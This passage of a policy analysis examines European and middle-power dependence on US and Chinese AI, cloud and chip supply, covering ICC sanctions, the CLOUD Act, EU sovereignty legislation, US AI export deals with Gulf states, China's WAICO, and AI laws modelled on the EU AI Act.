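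The exemption offers limited security, because the Treasury can withdraw it at any time. In the Asser Institute's *US sanctions against the ICC* (2026), the sanctions researcher James Patrick Sexton adds that companies in Europe and elsewhere will already be looking to leave, because the risk is too great for most of them. At the start of 2025, more than 90 per cent of the ICC's work depended directly or indirectly on American companies, according to a court official.

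Changing to a European supplier does not solve this problem. Executive Order 14203 forbids Americans from serving sanctioned people and bodies and exposes foreigners who do so to sanctions, as the Coalition for the ICC's *Open Letter to the European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen* (2026) explains. ProcoliX, a Dutch provider of cloud services and secure email, gave up its contracts with the court even before the October sanctions, according to the Russian trade publication CNews.

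The EU's Blocking Statute of 1996 forbids European companies to comply with foreign sanctions that the EU has listed. Reboul (2026), in *The Clock Is Ticking*, wants the Commission to activate it for the ICC before the 180-day licence expires on 7 April 2027. The Dutch foreign minister has called it the "nuclear option". By 4 December the Commission had published a notice to help the court's European suppliers carry on, but had not activated the statute, according to Anadolu Agency's *AB'nin UCM'yi ABD yaptırımlarından koruyacak "Engelleme Tüzüğü"ne ilişkin belirsizlik sürüyor*.

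Sexton doubts that the EU's blocking statute would work, because a bank choosing between a European fine and losing access to the American financial system will usually pay the fine. The EU's experience with Iran supports him. The EU updated the statute in 2018 to protect trade with Iran, but the French oil company Total and other large firms left the country anyway. The statute might do more for a small software company with no American customers and little need for dollars.

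### Why European servers do not remove American jurisdiction

Sanctions can stop a service, while the CLOUD Act lets American investigators obtain data. Congress passed it in 2018, after a federal appeals court had sided with Microsoft, which had refused to hand over emails stored in Dublin. A provider under US jurisdiction that receives a warrant or another legal order must now produce data in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever the data is stored. Keeping files in a data centre near Frankfurt therefore doesn't protect them from such an order if the provider's American parent can retrieve them.

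The provider may then face two conflicting laws. Under Article 48 of the GDPR, a foreign court order is not by itself sufficient reason to send personal data abroad. The CLOUD Act has a procedure for a provider to ask a judge to cancel an order that would make it break another country's law, but it applies only if that country has an agreement with the United States. The United Kingdom and Australia have such agreements. The EU opened negotiations on one in 2019.

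In June 2025 a French senator asked Microsoft France's legal director, Anton Carniaux, whether he could guarantee under oath that the company would never pass French citizens' data to American authorities without France's agreement. Carniaux said he could not, but added that this had never happened.

| American legal power | What the government can do | Does storage in Europe prevent it? | Better protection |
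|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | Stop American companies from serving a person or organisation | No | Suppliers and banks that do not need the American market |
| CLOUD Act | Obtain data that a provider controls | No | Encryption with keys that only the customer holds |
| Export controls | Bar foreigners from using a model | No | A model that customers run on their own machines |

Encryption protects stored files better than it protects data processed by an AI model. A customer can store an encrypted file in an American cloud without giving the provider the key, but a model normally has to process text in readable form. Special chips can shield the data during processing, but the customer must then trust the chip's maker.

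Separate rules govern whether European companies may send personal data to the United States. The Court of Justice struck down two arrangements allowing these transfers, in 2015 and 2020, because American intelligence agencies could obtain Europeans' data without adequate limits or legal remedies. The Commission approved a third, the EU–US Data Privacy Framework, in July 2023. American companies that commit to its privacy principles can receive Europeans' data without further safeguards.

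The EU-US Data Privacy Framework relies on limits that President Biden placed on US intelligence agencies by executive order, which a later president can revoke. In January 2025 Trump dismissed the three Democratic members of the board that oversees some of these limits, leaving it unable to take most formal decisions. The EU's General Court upheld the framework that September, in a case brought by the French politician Philippe Latombe. It judged the framework on the facts of 2023, when the Commission approved it, so the ruling leaves the effect of the later dismissals largely unresolved. Latombe appealed to the Court of Justice.

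If the framework fell, companies would turn to standard contractual clauses, which Milward told MPs were more expensive and complicated than official data agreements. Transfers would probably continue, but with more legal risk. Storing the data in Europe would avoid many of these transfers, but it would not remove the risks from the CLOUD Act and sanctions.

### Market shares in cloud services, models and chips

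Amazon, Microsoft and Google held about 70 per cent of the European cloud market in 2024, according to the market research firm Synergy Research Group. European providers' share had fallen from 29 per cent in 2017 to 15 per cent. The largest of them, SAP and Deutsche Telekom, had about 2 per cent each. European providers' revenue still grew because the whole market expanded quickly, but the American companies' revenue grew much faster.

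The available figures on AI models measure production better than use. Stanford University's AI Index counted 40 notable models from American organisations in 2024, 15 from Chinese ones and three from European ones. These counts exaggerate dependence for some users, because a European company can run a foreign open-weight model on its own servers.

Europe has almost no alternative to Nvidia for training large models. By common estimates, the company holds 80 to 90 per cent of the world market for AI chips. European factories made just under 10 per cent of the world's chips of all kinds in 2022, and the European Court of Auditors expected that share to reach only 11.7 per cent by 2030, against an EU target of 20 per cent.

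### Access to restricted models

The American government can also keep Europeans from using the newest models. In June 2026 it briefly banned foreign use of two Anthropic models, and the order covered citizens of allied countries. Federal officials vetted the first users of GPT-5.6 that month, so a European company's access depended on them as well as on OpenAI.

Companies make some of these decisions themselves, as Anthropic did when it offered Mythos to the EU's cybersecurity agency, which had no legal right to demand it. The Commission's powers under the AI Act do not entitle a hospital or a bank to use a model, and the Commission has little control over models that developers never offer in Europe.

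A delay of a few weeks in getting a new model would hardly matter to someone who uses a chatbot to write letters, but it could matter a great deal to a company that defends a power grid against hackers. A model that finds flaws in software helps whoever gets it first, so unlike most other customers, such a company cannot rely on last year's model.

### American pressure on EU rules

The Trump administration has also tried to change the rules that the EU applies to American companies. In February 2025 Trump signed a memorandum that threatened tariffs in response to foreign digital taxes, fines and regulations. That August he threatened to impose "substantial" new tariffs and limits on exports of American chips on countries with such rules. In November his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, linked lower tariffs on European steel and aluminium to changes in EU digital law.

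On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined Elon Musk's platform X €120 million under the Digital Services Act. Less than two weeks later, the US trade representative named European companies that could face restrictions in return, including SAP, Spotify and Mistral. On 23 December the State Department announced visa bans on five Europeans, whom it accused of pressing American platforms to censor Americans. They were Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who championed the Digital Services Act, two leaders of the German group HateAid, and the heads of two other organisations that campaign against online hate and disinformation.

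The EU has made some concessions to the United States. In a joint trade statement in August 2025, it promised not to introduce network usage fees, which would have made large platforms pay telecoms companies for the traffic they generate. It also said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips and to adopt American-style security rules to keep the technology from leaking. According to press reports, the EU's trade commissioner then held up a €2.95 billion fine against Google, but the Commission imposed it within days.

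American pressure therefore influenced some promises and perhaps the timing of a decision, but it did not make the EU repeal its main digital laws. It may also have deterred the Commission from opening some cases, but that effect is impossible to measure. The visa bans may discourage campaigners and officials more than companies, because someone who researches disinformation for a small charity has no legal department and may have family or work in the United States.

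### The Cloud and AI Development Act

On 3 June 2026 the Commission proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act as part of a package on technological sovereignty. *Cloud and AI development act* (2026), a briefing by the European Parliament's research service, says the act targets the EU's shortage of computing capacity and its dependence on foreign providers of cloud services and AI. In November, Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026) reported on efforts by members of Parliament to reduce that dependence. Parliament and the Council still have to agree on the text, so it is not yet binding.

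The proposal would sort cloud services into four assurance levels, which public bodies would use when buying cloud services. Tech Times' *EU Tech Sovereignty Laws Target Amazon, Microsoft, Google Cloud* (2026) argues that the CLOUD Act would prevent any American provider from meeting the standards for sensitive government work. The Computer and Communications Industry Association, whose members include Amazon and Google, calls the proposal discriminatory and warns that it would fragment the market (Peters, *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation*, 2026).

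In *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (Open Future, 2026), Zuzanna Warso and Kristina Irion conclude that the proposed rules are more likely to preserve the status quo than to change it. They object that the proposal presents dependence as a question of sovereignty but treats it as an information security risk. A ministry might find that its data is well protected and have no reason to ask whether it could change providers. They also criticise a legal threshold based on "the preservation of public order", which they think excludes too much of what public bodies do.

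Both criticisms could be right, because the strictest level may exclude American companies but apply to so few contracts that these companies keep most of their business. The law's effect will therefore depend more on how many public bodies have to use the strictest level than on how that level is worded.

### Gigafactories, public contracts and Mistral

The EU's largest AI spending plan is InvestAI, which the Commission announced in February 2025. It aims to mobilise €200 billion, most of it private money. Of this, €20 billion would go to up to five "AI gigafactories", which are data centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each. By June 2025, 76 groups had expressed interest in building them.

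A gigafactory with 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips running at 40 per cent of their maximum speed could train a model using 10²⁶ operations, the frontier threshold in California's law, in about 29 days. But the planned budget is small by American standards. Milward told MPs that Microsoft alone had recently committed about £23 billion to new investment in the United Kingdom, which is more than the EU's planned budget for all five sites.

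Public contracts could give European providers steadier income than a single grant. In October 2025 the Commission opened a €180 million, six-year tender for sovereign cloud services for EU institutions, and scored bidders on criteria such as ownership, exposure to foreign law and control of the supply chain. The tender is a useful test of the method, but €30 million a year is far too little to change a market worth about €61 billion in 2024.

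The French company Mistral is Europe's best-known developer of general-purpose models. In September 2025 it raised €1.7 billion, including €1.3 billion from ASML, at a valuation of €11.7 billion. Mistral publishes the weights of many of its models, so a ministry can run them on its own computers and keep them even if Mistral fails or an American firm buys it. Mistral gives European customers an alternative supplier of models, but it trains on Nvidia chips, sells some of its models through American clouds and has American investors.

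### Products sold as sovereign

American companies have responded to these worries with products for Europe. Amazon opened its European Sovereign Cloud in Germany in January 2026, with EU-based staff and a separate legal structure. Microsoft offers Azure Local, which Milward said can run some kinds of work "disconnectedly over a period of time". He also said Microsoft would defend its government customers in American courts "all the way to the extreme end".

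Critics call much of this "sovereignty washing" because the provider's American parent must still obey American law. They are right about sanctions and the CLOUD Act. A promise to challenge an order in court may delay it, but the company must comply if it loses. Local staff and disconnected operation do offer some protection against a sudden interruption, at least until the software needs an important update.

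The French company Thales controls S3NS, a cloud provider that runs Google's technology in France. In December 2025, S3NS qualified under SecNumCloud, a French security standard that limits foreign ownership. An American court would find it much harder to obtain a customer's data from Thales than from Google. But S3NS still needs new software from Google, much as TikTok's American joint venture depends on ByteDance. If the US government stopped the updates, the service would continue for a time but gradually become less secure.

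Nvidia also promotes "sovereign AI", meaning that each country should build its own AI infrastructure, usually with Nvidia's chips. A government that buys the chips gains control over which models it runs and who can see its data, but it still depends on Nvidia for the next generation of chips.

### Three strategies and their costs

Supporters of a full European stack want European suppliers at every layer, from chips to applications. The best-known plan, *EuroStack*, which the Bertelsmann Foundation published in 2025, puts the cost at about €300 billion over ten years. This estimate seems too low for complete independence. By March 2025 the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC had committed $165 billion to its Arizona site alone, nearly half of the EuroStack budget, and TSMC already had decades of experience. Even with the money, Europe would need years to train engineers and persuade customers to buy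 products that might at first be worse.

Relying on partners is the cheapest strategy at first. Milward argues that the countries that adopt a technology fastest often gain more than those that invent it, and that copying expensive infrastructure and models is a poor use of money. He also thinks the United States has no interest in damaging one of its greatest exports. Microsoft profits if governments accept this argument, but the history of electricity and computing gives some support to his claim about fast adoption.

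The second part is weaker after the ICC sanctions. Committee members reminded Milward that in January 2026 Trump had threatened eight NATO allies with tariffs over Greenland before backing down. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, asked what would stop a president from suspending cloud services next. Dependence also has a continuing cost. A 2025 study for Cigref, an association of large French companies and public bodies, estimated that Europeans spend €264 billion a year on American cloud services and business software. They receive valuable services for that money, so EuroStack could not simply recover it.

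A government can also take a middle course and control only the layers where an interruption would do the most harm or where it can replace a supplier cheaply. Office software is a good candidate. The German state of Schleswig-Holstein has been replacing Microsoft's programs with open-source ones. It expected to save more than €15 million in licence fees in 2026, against one-off spending of €9 million that year. Finnish researchers quoted in Demokraatti's *Tutkijat* (2026) think the ICC sanctions could finally persuade more Europeans to reduce their dependence on American technology.

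This selective strategy has a serious gap, because an opponent can exploit any dependence that remains. The ICC changed its office software but was still vulnerable through banks and nervous European suppliers. A government that wants to protect a court or a hospital therefore has to plan for payments and contracts as well as servers and models.

The selective strategy is still the most convincing of the three for essential public services, because some forms of dependence give a government much more time to react than others. A cloud company can close an account within a day, but a chip already installed in a European data centre normally keeps working after its maker stops selling there, as does a model whose weights are stored on the same machines. A hospital that runs an open-weight model on its own Nvidia chips would have years to find replacements, while one that uses the same model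 through an American cloud might have only as long as the next licence allows.

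## How the three powers compete for other countries

European governments can at least consider building their own chips, cloud services and models. Most other governments can't afford to, so they get them from abroad, and the United States and China both want to be the supplier. American officials offer the best hardware and in return want security controls and the exclusion of Chinese companies. China offers a place in a new international organisation and models that anyone can download. It asks for little openly, but it gains customers and diplomatic support. The EU has less technology to sell. It offers companies access to a market of about 450 million people if they obey its laws, and its AI Act gives other parliaments a text to copy.

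### The American AI Exports Program

President Trump ordered the American AI Exports Program in July 2025 to "ensure that American AI technologies, standards, and governance models are adopted worldwide", according to the order as quoted by CyberScoop. In *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026), the International Trade Administration asked groups of companies to assemble packages with five layers: hardware and cloud services, data systems, models, security, and applications for fields such as health care or farming. American diplomats then show foreign governments and companies a menu of approved packages.

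An American company must lead each consortium, and US content should make up at least 51 per cent of the value of the hardware. The Commerce Department counts value from manufacturing in the United States, which makes the threshold harder to meet because TSMC makes most advanced AI chips in Taiwan. The department can approve a package that falls short. No member, subcontractor or local partner may come from a "country of concern", such as China, or have a majority owner from one.

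Foreign companies can take part within limits. In exceptional cases, a "national champion" may supply the model or most of the hardware layer, but only in its home country. A consortium could therefore offer a package built around a closed model from Mistral to France, but not to Morocco.

Companies had submitted 78 applications by the deadline, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). On 16 November 2026 the department named the first 33 consortia. Nineteen companies lead them, including Microsoft and IBM, as Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs* (2026) reports. The consortia get faster reviews of export licences, help from diplomats and referrals for federal financing, but no guarantee of a licence, a loan or a customer. Since 30 November, companies have also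 been able to apply for support on a single deal without offering all five layers. The programme's name now includes "SI", for "Super Intelligence", because another executive order replaced the term "AI".

Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It’s Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, warned in June that the government might approve deals that companies would have pursued anyway. The first list of consortia partly supports this criticism. Salesforce, which leads one consortium, says its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries (Stan, 2026, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*). The call for proposals favoured markets where American help could persuade a buyer not to choose a Chinese supplier, but officials did not rank the applications and promised to approve every one that served the national interest. A contract that a consortium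 won against a Chinese bidder would be better evidence of whether the programme makes a difference, but the list is only a few weeks old.

### Data centres in the Gulf

The largest American deals began before the menu existed. In May 2025 Trump and the president of the United Arab Emirates unveiled plans for a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). The Emirati company G42 leads the project with American partners. At about 1.4 kilowatts for each H100 and its cooling, five gigawatts would power some 3.5 million of these chips. Zanon's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026) says the campus could consume the equivalent of a quarter of the country's current electricity demand. Much less capacity exists so far. In October 2026, EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims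 to Export AI Services* (2026) reported that the first 200 megawatts, 4 per cent of the total, should start operating that year.

The Emirates accepted several conditions. According to the White House, they promised to align their national security rules with American ones and to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those in the Emirates. American companies would operate the Abu Dhabi data centres. To reassure Washington, G42 had already removed Huawei equipment and sold its stakes in Chinese companies before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024.

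The chips still came slowly. In November 2025 the United States let G42 and the Saudi company Humain each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. The Russian trade site ServerNews, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that permission for much larger purchases followed in July 2026, after the Emirates had helped the American military campaign in the Middle East. This sequence suggests that American officials considered more than a buyer's security conditions, though it does not prove that they gave the permission in return for the help.

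Qatar's agreement of 23 November 2026 shows more clearly who would control the computing power. The United States will authorise up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). Of these, 100,000 are for Qatar's national AI company and 200,000 are for data centres that American companies run in Qatar. Operators must restrict physical and remote access and check who their customers are, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) monitors their compliance. The department compares these requirements to those in its earlier Gulf deals.

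Qatar will therefore have a great deal of computing power on its territory but directly control at most a third of it. The arrangement does give it some protection, because a future US president who wanted to cut Qatar off would also have to disrupt Microsoft, Google or whichever American companies had put their own chips there.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

On 16 July 2026, 29 countries, none of them EU members, signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among them, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries. The Asian signatories include Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan.

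WAICO is based in Shanghai and is independent of the United Nations, although the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, attended the signing ceremony, as Caixin Global (2026) reports. The agreement commits it to the purposes of the UN Charter and to "extensive consultation", according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). CADE's *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) also mentions a "people-centred" approach to AI. These are principles, and China presents the organisation as a forum for cooperation, not a regulator. The European Commission, by contrast, can fine a company in Jakarta over AI it sells in Europe.

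China could still gain influence through WAICO. In *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence?*, Mok describes a long-standing Chinese preference for rules that governments negotiate among themselves over the looser system in which companies, researchers and civil society groups also take part. WAICO, a new organisation of governments with its staff in Shanghai, suits that preference. If its members adopt technical standards that Chinese products already meet, Chinese suppliers will find it easier to sell to them.

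However, membership is weak evidence of loyalty. The Indonesian analyst Ronny Sasmita, in CHOICE's *China-US Algorithmic Cold War and Europe’s Strategic Dilemma*, thinks many members mainly want technology and investment. He also warns that influence does not require formal allegiance, because a country that has built its systems around one supplier may find it expensive to switch.

### Chinese models abroad

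Chinese open-weight models have probably done more than diplomacy to spread Chinese AI. Researchers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Hugging Face found that Chinese models accounted for about 17 per cent of downloads from Hugging Face's platform in the year to August 2025, slightly more than American ones. Downloads are a poor measure of use, because one copy can serve a million people and automated software may fetch the same file every day.

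OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models, measures use more directly. In a study published in December 2025 with the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, it reported that Chinese open-weight models handled about 1 per cent of its weekly traffic in late 2024 and nearly 30 per cent in some weeks of 2025, with an average of about 13 per cent over the year. Its customers are mostly programmers who compare prices, so Chinese models' share is likely to be lower among the general public.

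Which chatbot people use depends heavily on which ones they can get. Microsoft estimated in January 2026 that DeepSeek had 56 per cent of the chatbot market in Belarus, 49 per cent in Cuba and 43 per cent in Russia, where sanctions or company policies restrict American services. It also estimated that DeepSeek use was two to four times as high in Africa as in other regions. Microsoft competes with DeepSeek and has a reason to stress the threat, but the pattern is plausible because DeepSeek's chatbot is free and many Africans can't afford a $20 subscription.

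A government that runs a Chinese open-weight model on its own computers doesn't have to worry that Beijing will cut off access, but it still needs chips. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to CHOICE. At four bits each, they take up 1,400 gigabytes, so just holding the model in memory would require ten of Nvidia's H200s. A country that chooses a Chinese model may therefore run it on American hardware, depending on China for the next version and on the United States for more computing power.

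### Laws that resemble the AI Act

The Brussels effect can work through governments or companies. South Korea, Brazil and Vietnam are good tests of its effect on governments because all three have written broad AI laws or bills since the Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021.

| | EU AI Act | South Korea's AI Basic Act | Brazil's bill, Senate version | Vietnam's AI law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Applies in stages from February 2025 | In force since 22 January 2026 | Passed the Senate in December 2024 | In force since 1 March 2026 |
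| Banned uses | Yes | None | Yes, for "excessive risk" | Yes, in a list of prohibited acts |
| Risk classes | High-risk, with transparency duties for some other systems | "High-impact" | High-risk | High, medium and low |
| General-purpose models | Duties for all, and more for systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Safety duties above 10²⁶ operations | Duties for general-purpose and generative systems, and more for systemic risk | No separate chapter |
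| Maximum fine | 7% of worldwide turnover or €35 million for banned uses; 3% or €15 million for general-purpose models | 30 million won (about $20,000) | 50 million reais (about $9 million) per violation | Left to government decrees |

The risk classes are the clearest sign of European influence. South Korea's list of high-impact uses includes hiring, loans, medical devices and public services, much like the AI Act's high-risk lists. Legislators facing the same problems could have reached some of these categories independently, but the overall structure, in which riskier uses carry heavier duties, closely follows the European design.

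The three countries borrowed much less of the AI Act's strictness. Under South Korean law, the largest fine is less than one engineer's annual salary, and the government promised not to impose any fines for at least a year. The law's computing threshold matches California's, not the EU's. Brazil's bill caps fines at 50 million reais, the same as the country's 2018 data protection law, which drew heavily on the GDPR. The bill goes further than the AI Act in one respect, since it would make developers pay for copyrighted works they use in training.

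Vietnam moved away from the European model while drafting its AI law. An early version had four risk levels, including an "unacceptable" one, but the final law has three. Like the AI Act, it prohibits exploiting vulnerable people, but it also prohibits spreading false content that seriously threatens national security or public order. Officials in a one-party state can use such a clause against critics, so a government can adopt the form of the European law for purposes closer to China's.

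South Korea and Vietnam began applying their rules for dangerous uses of AI before the EU, which postponed its own. Other parliaments therefore had no European experience to learn from. Other countries chose not to follow the EU at all. Japan's AI law, passed in May 2025, includes no fines, and India decided in November 2025 to rely on guidelines and existing law.

### Why companies rarely extend the AI Act

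Whether a company finds it cheaper to follow an EU rule everywhere depends on what the rule requires. If the AI Act makes OpenAI test a frontier model more thoroughly, users in Brazil benefit too, because they get the same model. But a company can limit notices and opt-outs to people in Europe. Anyone in the world can read the summaries of training data that the Act requires companies to publish.

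There is better evidence that companies separate Europe from other markets. In September 2024 Meta denied EU-based developers a licence for the versions of Llama 3.2 that can process images, and it did the same with Llama 4 the following year. Google and Meta also launched chatbots later in Europe than elsewhere. These decisions had more to do with privacy law and general uncertainty than with the AI Act, but they show that it is practical for companies to treat Europe differently.

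OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the EU's Code of Practice and apply their safety frameworks to models they sell worldwide. The companies had such frameworks before the code existed, and the code drew on them, so the Brussels effect does not explain why they adopted them. California now requires similar documents. At most, EU law makes it harder for these companies to abandon practices they had already chosen.

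Mok accepts that the GDPR spread both through companies and through other countries' legislation, but argues that this effect is weaker for AI because countries want models in their own languages and because the United States and China back their industries with subsidies and export controls. The evidence supports him on companies. It is more favourable to the EU on legislation, although other governments have copied mainly the AI Act's categories.

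American officials would like other countries to copy fewer European rules. In June 2026 the State Department announced a declaration favouring growth over restrictions as part of Pax Silica, its partnership on AI supply chains. *US Launches Pax Silica AI Partnership for Tech Supply Chains* (2026), a report by the Indian news agency IANS, lists Germany and the Netherlands among the new signatories. The AI Act applies in both countries, so signing the declaration evidently does not require a country to give up European rules.

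### How Brazil deals with all three

Brazil has accepted something from each power. It helped found WAICO, and its Senate passed a bill with European risk classes. In January 2026 Brazil and the EU recognised each other's data protection as adequate, so personal data can move freely between them. Microsoft promised in 2024 to invest 14.7 billion reais (about $2.7 billion) in cloud services and AI there. In December 2025 TikTok announced a data centre in the northeastern state of Ceará, with planned spending of more than 200 billion reais.

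None of these arrangements formally excludes the others. A Brazilian ministry could buy an American package for its tax office, run a Chinese open-weight model in schools and apply a European-style law to both. The restrictions apply to particular projects. For example, a company with a Chinese majority owner could not install the American package, even if all its staff were Brazilian.

The American licence requirement of November 2026 for advanced chips is a more serious limit. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gives the risk of smuggling as the reason in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The requirement covers Brazil and Indonesia, which both helped found WAICO, but it also covers Singapore, which signed the Pax Silica declaration. This suggests that it isn't a punishment for founding WAICO. BIS also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import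 restrictions and tighter licensing, which gives Brazil a reason to watch its Chinese customers more closely.

TikTok's planned data centre in Ceará, Brazil, would be subject to American rules if it used American chips. The new US limit on renting computing power to Chinese companies exempts commercial recommendation systems, so TikTok could use the chips to rank videos without exceeding it. If ByteDance used many of them to train chatbots, the operator would need a licence. A Brazilian operator would also need a licence to import the chips, while an American operator would be exempt if it met the reporting requirements. Brazil can keep its relationships with all three powers, but officials in Washington would have a say in how a Chinese company used the data centre.

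Brazil's independence has also brought it trade penalties. In July 2025 Trump announced a 50 per cent tariff on Brazilian goods, mainly over the prosecution of former president Jair Bolsonaro, but he also complained about Brazilian court orders against American social media companies. Sasmita describes Indonesia's similar policy as "strategic diversification" and thinks the room for it is shrinking as AI becomes more closely tied to chips and national security.

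### Can middle powers keep a choice?

The Chinese academic Huang Ping argues that the EU and countries such as Japan, Canada and India will depend on American or Chinese technology whatever they do. He expects them to become the main markets in the competition between Washington and Beijing (Wang, 2026, *EU tech sovereignty may be ‘illusion’ as China, US dominate AI*). He wants China to take advantage of Trump's treatment of allies and make its products "indispensable" to them.

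The sums support the first part of the argument. Canada's national AI strategy of June 2026 has a budget of C$2.3 billion (US$1.6 billion), while the chips that Qatar may buy are worth tens of billions of dollars. But Huang's advice to Beijing is also a good reason for other countries to be careful. A supplier that a country cannot replace can threaten to stop supplying it, as China did with rare earths.

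Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) agrees that no middle power alone can match the United States or China, but argues that together they can preserve "meaningful technological agency". Larouche's proposal that the EU ally with the middle powers rests on a similar hope. Governments could share data centres, agree on common security tests, or buy cloud services jointly and insist on contracts that make it easy to change supplier. A company can ignore that demand more easily from one small customer than from twenty countries.

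Middle powers also control chokepoints. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea could in theory threaten to withhold chipmaking machines and memory chips if the United States cut off one of them, but they would hesitate because all three rely on American military protection and the Dutch machine maker ASML needs American parts. They have also joined Pax Silica, which ties them more closely to the United States.

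Huang and Brookings disagree more about how much independence a country needs to have a choice than about technology. If a country must build its own frontier models and chips, Huang is right about nearly every country. But a country can bargain over models and chips it can't make itself if it has two suppliers and can afford to switch between them. Chinese open-weight models already give countries an alternative to American models. There is still no comparable alternative for the most advanced chips, and cooperation among middle powers will not produce one soon.
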